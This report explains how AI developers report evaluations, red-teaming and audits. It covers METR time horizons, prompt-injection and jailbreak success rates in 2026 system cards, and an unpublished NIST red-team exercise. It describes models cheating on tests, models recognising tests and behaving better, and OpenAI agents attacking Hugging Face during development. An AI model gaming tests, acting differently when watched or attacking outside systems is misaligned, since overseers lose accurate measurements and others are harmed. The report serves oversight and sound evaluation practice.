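The way evaluators score cheating can make a much larger difference. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

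The gap is so wide because of how the method works. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve is nearly flat at that point, a modest change in the success rate changes that length a lot. For example, if the success rate falls by only 8 percentage points each time the task length doubles, raising it by 20 points increases the length at the crossing by two and a half doublings, or almost sixfold.

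When a model cheats on a test, no single scoring rule shows how capable it is. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task properly, while counting it as a success may overestimate the model, because finding a loophole in a test is a different skill from doing the work. Leaving the run out avoids assuming either result but shrinks the sample, and the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those left out. A developer should report the score under each rule, as METR did, along with the number of runs in which the model cheated, because frequent cheating is itself a safety finding.

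The grader also needs checking, because many tests use an AI model to grade long answers, and some models give higher marks to answers from their own model family. STREAM requires the developer to name the grading model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

### Human baselines

Google DeepMind's June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not whether it was as good as a specialist. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests, and the differences on the other three could be due to chance. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can make steady progress look unremarkable even after the models have overtaken experts.

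They acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. On the virology test, the human experts took the harder version, in which they had to pick every correct answer, while Gemini took the easier one, so that part of the comparison favors Gemini.

If the participants in a human baseline are tired, poorly paid or short of time, they will score badly and the model will look more dangerous than it is. STREAM therefore requires reports to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use and what motivated them. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a score that a panel of experts agreed in advance would be worrying.

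### What small samples can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for them to attack. One model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (saved version) completed it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, much of the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

| Result | Observed success rate | True rates compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
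|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | About 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to nearly 14% |

The two ranges for the cyber tests overlap heavily. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and other tests could support that, but these 20 runs are weak evidence for it. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

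The same results are much stronger evidence about whether the model can complete the attack at all. Three successes show that it can, at least on this network. Even at a 7% success rate, the bottom of the range, an attacker with five attempts would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. A card should therefore state which question a result is meant to answer.

Failures need more attempts to be convincing. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail every time in about 5% of such tests, because 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly 0.05. So 20 failures can't rule out a rate of nearly 14% with 95% confidence, and at that rate an attacker with five attempts would probably succeed at least once. (This is a one-sided limit, since the question is only how high the rate could be.)

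If no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. The limit is 15% for 20 attempts, and a developer that wants to rule out a success rate above 1% needs about 300 attempts without a success.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the conditions that matter. Three hundred failed attempts with poor prompts may show only that the prompts were poor. Repeating one task 300 times also reveals little about other tasks, so a card should report the numbers of tasks and attempts separately.

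### Training data and test recognition

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. Suppose it has seen 20 of 100 questions and gets them all right, but answers only 40 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 60% overall but 50% on the questions it hasn't seen.

Developers can look for overlap by searching the training data for passages from the test, then report the scores on matching and non-matching questions separately. The search will miss some paraphrases and translations, so a low overlap figure does not prove that the model never saw the material. Reporting the overlap is still much more informative than reporting nothing, but none of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI disclosed it for their capability tests.

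Overlap between training and test data tends to make a model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, so the result overstates the danger. But in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on the same requests can make the model look safer than it is. A developer should check for overlap in both types of test, although the FMTI question covers only capabilities.

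A model that has never seen a test's questions may still infer from an artificial scenario that it is being tested, then behave better than it would in real use or hide a skill. Developers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its behaviour with and without them.

Suppose a model mentions being tested in 40% of runs, and takes a harmful action in 1% of those runs and 6% of the others. The overall rate is 4%. The 6% figure may be a better guide to real use, though the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the developer should also make the scenario more realistic and report whether the results change.

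### From a score to a conclusion

Some tests can show that a model is not dangerous but can't show that it is. STREAM gives the example of a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores lower than science graduates probably lacks expert laboratory skills. A model that scores higher may have those skills or may only be good at multiple-choice questions, so the developer needs to run harder tests. A model card should state which scores would count as strong evidence in either direction, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the results.

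The developer should then explain how it combined the results. STREAM gives the example of a company that tells two government institutes, before testing begins, that it will move a model to a higher risk level if the model meets three of five conditions. The conditions include beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Anyone who later reads the results can check whether the company followed its rule.

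STREAM lets developers depart from the rule if they learn something during testing that justifies a different conclusion, as long as the report acknowledges the change. It also requires the report to mention any notable disagreements about what the results meant, and to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. Having only a few hours would suggest that the results had little influence on the decision to release the model.

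### How much developers report

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts usually assessed each test independently, then all three authors discussed their judgements and invited the companies to object.

OpenAI's reporting at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human baselines. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one company, and 8 were fully met by at least one. A company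 could therefore improve its reporting a lot by copying what its competitors already do.

No company met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic came closest on the last by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how it would combine the results to judge whether the risk was higher or lower.

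The lack of examples matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers could not tell whether answering them required simple facts or detailed planning. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points.

STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these cards, so the missing items do not show that the companies ignored an agreed standard. The three people who scored the cards had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. The study's results are from spring 2025 and can't show how good the cards of late 2026 are, and the scorers' impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

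The 2025 FMTI covers more companies in less depth. Wan and colleagues found a sharp drop between disclosing that a model is capable and disclosing that it may be dangerous:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Enough code and prompts for outsiders to reproduce the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

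Every company except Midjourney reported capability results, but only IBM had reproducible risk tests. Capability scores help sell a model, so companies have a commercial reason to publish them. Reproducibility is also harder to demand for risk tests than for capability tests, because nobody should publish the full question set for a test of bioweapons knowledge. But a developer can publish a score without publishing the questions, so the need for secrecy can't explain why nine companies did not earn the point for risk results at release.

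### What Evaluation Cards add

STREAM helps readers assess one document, but results for the same model may also appear on leaderboards, in research papers and on company blogs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a public tool that gathers these results and shows what information is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

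The tool traces each score to a specific test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can then check whether another model's "MATH" score comes from the same test.

Each result then comes with information on four questions:

- whether the settings needed to repeat the test are public
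- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and what risks the benchmark itself carries
- whether scores from different sources are comparable

The tool lets readers choose a technical view or a plain-language summary, and it doesn't assign grades. Its main advantage over a checklist is that it collects much of the information automatically instead of relying on developers to fill in another form.

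Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their collection were missing at least one basic setting. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average, while the developers supplied none.

The figure of exactly zero may be too low, because the tool takes its data from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions and may miss settings that a developer put in a long system card. The finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the desired documentation has a similar weakness. The tool had matching descriptive records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no such record, and some of the missing documentation may exist elsewhere.

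For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 181 cases, different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the tool applies the same threshold to large and small tests. Others may come from different prompts or settings, but readers often can't tell which because most settings are missing.

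Evaluation Cards complement STREAM. They can show that two scores for the same model conflict, while STREAM requires the developer to explain what a score means for a particular threat and how it affected the decision to release the model.

### What developers can safely withhold

Details that would help someone cause harm are usually a small part of a report, and a developer can replace them with something useful.

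| Detail to withhold | What to publish instead |
|---|---|
| Biology: names of pathogens, genetic changes and laboratory steps | A redacted question and answer that still show the type of task, the length of the answer and how difficult the question is compared with the rest |
| Biology: the full set of questions in a private test | The number of questions, who wrote and checked them, and one example |
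| Cyber: flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and working exploits | The number and type of systems in the test, the number and severity of the flaws, and how many attempts the model needed |
| Both: elicitation methods that would help attackers | The number and general type of methods, the hours testers spent on them, and a statement from an outside body that has seen the details |

Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, the details are much less dangerous and the AI developer can publish them. Until then, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its report, a short code computed from the exact text. Anyone can later check the full report against the hash to confirm that it has not changed. Dangerous knowledge in biology rarely becomes less dangerous in this way, so a developer may never be able to publish some details.

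For those details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing the material with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report. A report that does this gets full credit under STREAM. The statement should specify what the body saw and concluded, because "an independent expert reviewed our tests" could mean anything from a short meeting to weeks of work. An outside evaluator can also publish its own account, as SecureBio has done for some of its assessments of unreleased models, including GPT-5.5.

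Developers also worry that later models might train on published test questions. Publishing one example carries little of this risk because it exposes only that question, which the developer should then stop using in the score.

Safety is a weak reason to withhold the number of tasks and attempts, the scores, the confidence intervals or the human baseline. A high score might attract people who want to misuse the model, but they would still have to get past its safeguards, and a developer that announces extra protections against bioweapons has already drawn attention to the danger. Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold some elicitation methods, since competitors may find them valuable. A statement from an outside body can cover those methods too.

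### Applying the checklist to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity after the model scored perfectly on a public test of known vulnerabilities and found two previously unknown flaws in an internal evaluation.

Both tests have a clear purpose, but the internal evaluation matters more because it better matches the "Critical" threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Readers can check Astra's system card for how many systems the evaluation covered and how well protected they were.

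The interpretation of both results depends on the number of attempts. Finding two new flaws in ten attempts would be much more remarkable than finding two in ten thousand, though either could be dangerous if attempts are cheap. If the public test had 20 tasks, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 86% on similar tasks, by the same calculation as for 20 failures.

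Overlap with training data is a bigger concern for the public test than for the internal evaluation, which used flaws that nobody had found. Descriptions of the public test's known vulnerabilities, and sometimes working exploits, are available online, so the model may have been trained on them.

The remaining items to look for are which version of Astra each test used, what safeguards and tools it had, what counted as a success, how long human experts would need for the same work, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the tests. Gaps in some of these would barely weaken OpenAI's conclusion. For example, if the testers used an early version or weak prompts, the released model is probably even more capable and would still belong at the "Critical" level.

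OpenAI clearly linked its cybersecurity results to a conclusion by naming the level and tightening its protections. The link is weaker for loss of control because the card gave no tier, as the Midas Project complained. Readers can study any relevant test results for that risk, but they can't compare them with a stated conclusion.

Concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability takes more evidence than concluding that it has one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks "CB-2" capabilities, those for novel weapons, but weak elicitation, testing an early version of the model or making too few attempts could each produce that result by mistake. Gaps in Anthropic's evidence therefore matter much more than gaps in OpenAI's evidence that Astra is dangerous.

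## Reporting red-teaming and tests of safeguards

Developers often describe their red-teaming in a single phrase. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor. Readers can't tell from this phrase whether three engineers spent an afternoon on the testing or fifty specialists attacked the finished product for two months, or whether the attackers succeeded.

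### What to report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has much more detail than the overview. The table lists what a developer should report about red-teaming, next to what OpenAI reported about its search for jailbreaks in Astra.

| Item | What the developer should report | What OpenAI reported for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Who they were, what expertise they had, and whether they were people or programs | Internal and outside testers, and automated attackers |
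| Effort | Hours of work, or computing time for programs | An estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated testing |
| Harms in scope | Which harms the testers tried to cause | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, with a focus on jailbreaks that work for many different requests |
| Access | What the testers could see and change | Much of the internal testing had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules |
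| Safeguards | Which were on | On for this testing, off for a separate set of jailbreak tests |
| Success | What counted, who judged it, and how severe it was | For known cyber jailbreaks, whether they led to a qualifying exploit on a benchmark |
| Findings | How many attacks worked, and how serious they were | No exploits from known jailbreaks or variations on them; "additional jailbreaks" that drew out help with developing exploits |
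| Fixes | What the developer changed | Mitigations for the new jailbreaks |
| Retest | Whether the attacks still worked afterwards | Testing of the mitigations was continuing |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong | Some jailbreaks that work for many requests probably still exist, though OpenAI tries to make them costly to find |

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a safeguard works when the testers had more access. OpenAI's internal testers, for example, could often see why an attack had failed and adjust it. If testers with that advantage find nothing, outsiders will probably struggle too, but a better-informed attacker might succeed where testers with ordinary accounts found nothing.

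The amount of effort is harder to interpret. One chip would take about 23 years to do 200,000 hours of work, and OpenAI's figure excludes the computing power that the attacking programs used. OpenAI points out that better attackers achieve more with the same computing power, so the figure is a poor basis for comparing companies. For human testers, readers need to know their expertise and how much time they had. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had four business days to evaluate Astra before release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to.

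OpenAI's account is least informative about what the search found. "Additional jailbreaks" could mean two or two hundred, and help with an exploit could be anything from a hint to working code. The retest matters because a fix may block the exact prompt the testers used but not close variants. A developer should have the original testers attack the fixed version, since they know best how to vary the attacks that worked.

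### What counts as a success

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. In practice this is usually the share of harmful goals they achieved, however many attempts each goal took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of these rates are often meaningless, partly because researchers seldom define success precisely.

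For example, Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a study that used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. If a model answers all ten, the attack's success rate is 100%, even though the model may have done very little harm.

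A developer should describe the goals of its red-teaming and report the number of successes at each level of severity, because one complete set of instructions for a weapon matters more than a hundred answers that any encyclopaedia contains. When red-teaming aims only to show that a failure is possible, a single severe example is the main result.

The grader, often another AI model, can also distort the rate by missing real successes or counting harmless answers as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate a developer should expect to measure:

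measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and one system looks safer. This can happen in practice. Researchers found that graders often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

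The problem is worse when successes are rare. Suppose attacks really succeed 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but also counts 2% of the harmless answers as successes. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes will be false alarms. A developer can correct for this by having human experts check a sample of the grader's decisions separately for each model in the comparison.

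### Why the number of attempts matters

OpenAI published two results for Astra that both come to 8.5% but measure different things. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, so it failed to refuse 8.5%. In the system card, 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections succeeds in a given scenario. If each injection had an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 15 would succeed about 74% of the time.

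If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reports only the 2% could leave readers thinking that the model almost always resists attacks.

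The formula can also overstate the danger, because a 2% average may hide large differences between requests. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests. In one case, each request works 2% of the time. In another, ten requests work 20% of the time and the other ninety never work. The average for a single attempt is 2% in both cases, but the results diverge as the attempts increase:

| Attempts at each request | Each request works 2% of the time | Ten work 20% of the time, ninety never |
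|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

According to VentureBeat, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded about 99% of the time within 25 attempts. The difference suggests that some attacks or tasks were much harder than others.

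Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from each refusal and so has a better chance on the next try. A test that repeats fixed prompts may therefore underestimate what a patient person could do. OpenAI also tested Astra against programs that adjust their strategy during a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. However, a company that bans accounts after suspicious requests may stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt.

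Because of these complications, nobody can reliably work out the rate for 200 attempts from the rate for one. The developer should measure and publish the rate at several numbers of attempts, and explain how many a real attacker could make. That number can be very large for prompt injection, because thousands of AI agents may read a malicious instruction that an attacker plants on a single web page. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but at that rate an instruction that reached 1,000 agents would still succeed about twice.

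Chouldechova and colleagues show how misleading it can be to compare success rates based on different numbers of attempts. A published comparison of two jailbreaking techniques gave success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first technique had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also put a set of unaltered harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each and succeeded on 83% of them. The study that created the requests had reported 31% with a single attempt. Their settings and grader differed from that study's, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

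### Results with and without safeguards

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported the 200-attempt result with and without added safeguards. Attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards prevented about a quarter of the successes. The rate without safeguards overstates the risk to ordinary customers, but readers need it to know how badly exposed those customers would be if the safeguards failed.

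OpenAI's tests of Astra in simulated workplaces give another reason to report both. The company measured how often models caused harm, such as unauthorised transactions or data leaks, with and without a policy on when they should ask for the user's approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

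The policy more than halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but made little difference to Astra's. A reader who saw only the right-hand column could not tell that most of Astra's improvement came from the model itself.

A developer can't work out how much protection several safeguards give together by testing each one alone. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of harmful answers. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If both fail on the same requests, 10% get through. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on biological risks separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. This is sensible, but only a test of the whole system can show how well it worked.

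Safeguards can also vary between products. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has a different level of safeguards. OpenAI monitors Astra for harmful actions that the user did not request, but not in one of its interfaces for software developers, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. AI developers who report a result "with safeguards" should therefore name the product and the safeguards that were on.

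A developer should report how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests as well as how well it stops attacks, because a safeguard that blocked everything would otherwise score perfectly. In OpenAI's tests of its models' own refusals, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious biology requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless biology requests wrongly refused also doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI called this a slight regression. Many readers will accept it in exchange for safer responses, but biologists who depend on the model may not.

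### How three system cards from 2026 compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both published attack success rates for prompt injection in 2026, in different forms.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra, September | Claude Opus 4.6, February |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacks took place | Coding, tool use and computer use, with one combined rate | Separate rates for each setting, including 0% in a restricted coding environment |
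| Attempts | Up to 15 | Up to 200 |
| Safeguards | On | Results with and without |
| Success rate at the highest number of attempts | 8.5% | 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without, when operating a graphical interface |

Anthropic's breakdown is more useful to a customer because a company that uses Opus 4.6 only for restricted coding work faces a very different risk from one that lets it operate a computer, and a combined rate would hide that difference. The strength of OpenAI's result is that Gray Swan ran the test using 1,810 attacks from competitions in which outsiders try to break AI systems, so the attacks weren't limited to what OpenAI's own staff could think of.

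The two rates don't show that Astra is safer than Opus 4.6, because the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts all differ. VentureBeat faced the same problem in an earlier comparison, because Anthropic had reported how many attacks its safeguards prevented, while OpenAI had reported a score for how well models resolved conflicts between instructions. A fair comparison requires someone to run the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan (2026) does this in its self-funded public tracker and lets others reuse the results.

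A developer's comparison with its own older models can be unfair too. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts from programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models naturally did badly, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the test probably exaggerates Astra's progress. Half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

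OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports a setback more openly. Resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and the company responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly, though he considered the problem only partly mitigated. To judge the fix, a reader should compare rates from the same test for the old model and for the new model before and after the adjustment.

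### How many companies report on their safeguards

The 2025 FMTI also covered the safeguards that developers add to a model in the later stages of training. Wan and colleagues found that the number of companies fell at each step from naming a safeguard to proving that it works:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| A list of its safeguards | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
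| Which risk each safeguard addresses | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the test | 0 | None |

The second step matters because outsiders can't test whether a safeguard works unless they know what it is meant to prevent. If a developer lists "safety training" without naming a risk, a reader can't tell whether the training is meant to stop bomb-making instructions, insults or both.

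The zero is easier to defend than the other low numbers, because prompts that show where a safeguard fails can also be used to get round it. But a developer could publish its grading instructions and code, along with prompts that no longer work, so that others could check the method. The ten companies that did not report how well their safeguards work have less excuse, since a success rate does not reveal how to carry out an attack.

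### The US government exercise that nobody published

Organizations other than developers also keep findings private. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform for building AI models, a generator of video avatars and a security product.

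The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that researchers found 139 new ways to get round AI systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups, and other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. NIST completed a report but never released it.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the study to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed. In July 2025, the Trump administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing.

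The figure of 139 is hard to interpret on its own. That is fewer than two findings per person per day across four very different products, and some could be trivial while others are serious. The report might have made clear how serious they were. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers may have learned of the flaws and fixed them, but their customers had no way to check.

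Security concerns could justify withholding the methods, at least until the companies had fixed the flaws, but not the number of findings for each product and type of harm. The researchers also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use. Publishing that finding would have helped everyone who relied on the framework without helping attackers.

### What developers can delay or summarise

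A working jailbreak is more dangerous to publish than most test results because anyone can copy it. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of Astra's card as a public summary of an internal report, and says the full report contains details that might help attackers. OpenAI used the internal report in deciding to release the model. It also showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks to a few trusted outsiders and kept them out of the card.

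This division is reasonable as long as the summary states how serious the findings were as frankly as the full report does. The summary can leave out prompts, transcripts and the exact weaknesses of a filter.

A developer can reasonably delay publishing details of a serious flaw while it remains open. It should still set a date for publishing at least a summary, because some flaws are never fully fixed. Even after the developer fixes its own model, the details may not be safe to publish, since an attack developed against one model sometimes works on another. The developer should first warn other companies privately, and it may have to keep the method secret permanently.

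A summary of one finding could read as follows, with invented details:

> Two outside biosecurity specialists spent 60 hours attacking the finished product with all safeguards on. They found three ways to obtain restricted laboratory advice. We rated one as severe, because the advice was complete and accurate, and the other two as moderate. We changed the filter, and the same specialists then tried 40 variants of each attack. No variant of the severe attack worked. One of the moderate attacks still works about once in 20 attempts, and we rely on account monitoring to catch it.

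This passage wouldn't help an attacker much, but it has enough detail for a reader to question the results. For instance, 40 failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of up to about 7% for the severe attack, even if the variants are a fair sample of what an attacker would try. A careful reader would also ask how quickly the monitoring detects an attacker who needs only 20 attempts.

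## Disclosing outside evaluations and audits

SecureBio spent four business days testing GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. That may be enough to learn something about the model's knowledge of biology, but testing the model can't show whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. Someone has to read the company's records and talk to its staff to find that out. A phrase like "external assessment" in a system card could mean either kind of work, so the developer should say which it was.

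### Testing a model and auditing a company

In an outside test, evaluators give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams assessed, among other things, whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

An audit examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor also compares the company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. This covers matters that testing a model cannot show, such as how the company guards its model weights and who approves a release. For example, one question in the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI was whether OpenAI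 had privately assigned the risk tiers in its framework, which an auditor with access to the company's files could check.

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures rather than the model, and models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, wants to do more work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

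Some outside reviews fall between a test and a full audit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and other internal data to check one part of Anthropic's reasoning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have reached that view from the public report alone.

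Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. Until then, developers largely decide whether to have one and on what terms, so they should disclose those terms.

### Ten things to disclose

The same ten facts help a reader judge a test or an audit. The table applies them to an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The details come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a summary of it, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's response comes from a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

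| What to disclose | The METR assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who did the work | METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| Who chose and paid them | Anthropic invited METR, which took no payment |
| Scope | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Access | Internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use; about 15 staff interviews |
| Time allowed | Eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October |
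| Methods | Trends in test scores, with a check on how other reasonable analyses would change the estimate |
| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis |
| Who controlled the text | METR reached its own conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything that was not public |
| What was redacted | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| How the developer responded | McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions |

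METR's main finding was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. A reader who knew only that would probably trust it too much or too little. METR had access to internal data for eleven weeks, which is a good reason to take the estimate seriously, but because of the redactions, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can fully check it. METR also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

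A developer should list every outside evaluation it commissioned for a model, including any it doesn't quote. Otherwise, it could mention only the reassuring ones. Suppose five teams test a model with a dangerous ability, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one team misses the ability, and the developer could mention only that team's report.

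Evaluators need time to design tests, fix faults and run the tests again. SecureBio, for instance, reduced the scope of its work on Astra. NPR reports that other evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If a card states how many days the evaluators had, readers can discount rushed results.

Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when AI companies do not pay them. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it depends on them for free access to products and to unreleased models, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Few people outside AI companies understand these models well enough to evaluate them, so a rule against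 all such ties would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

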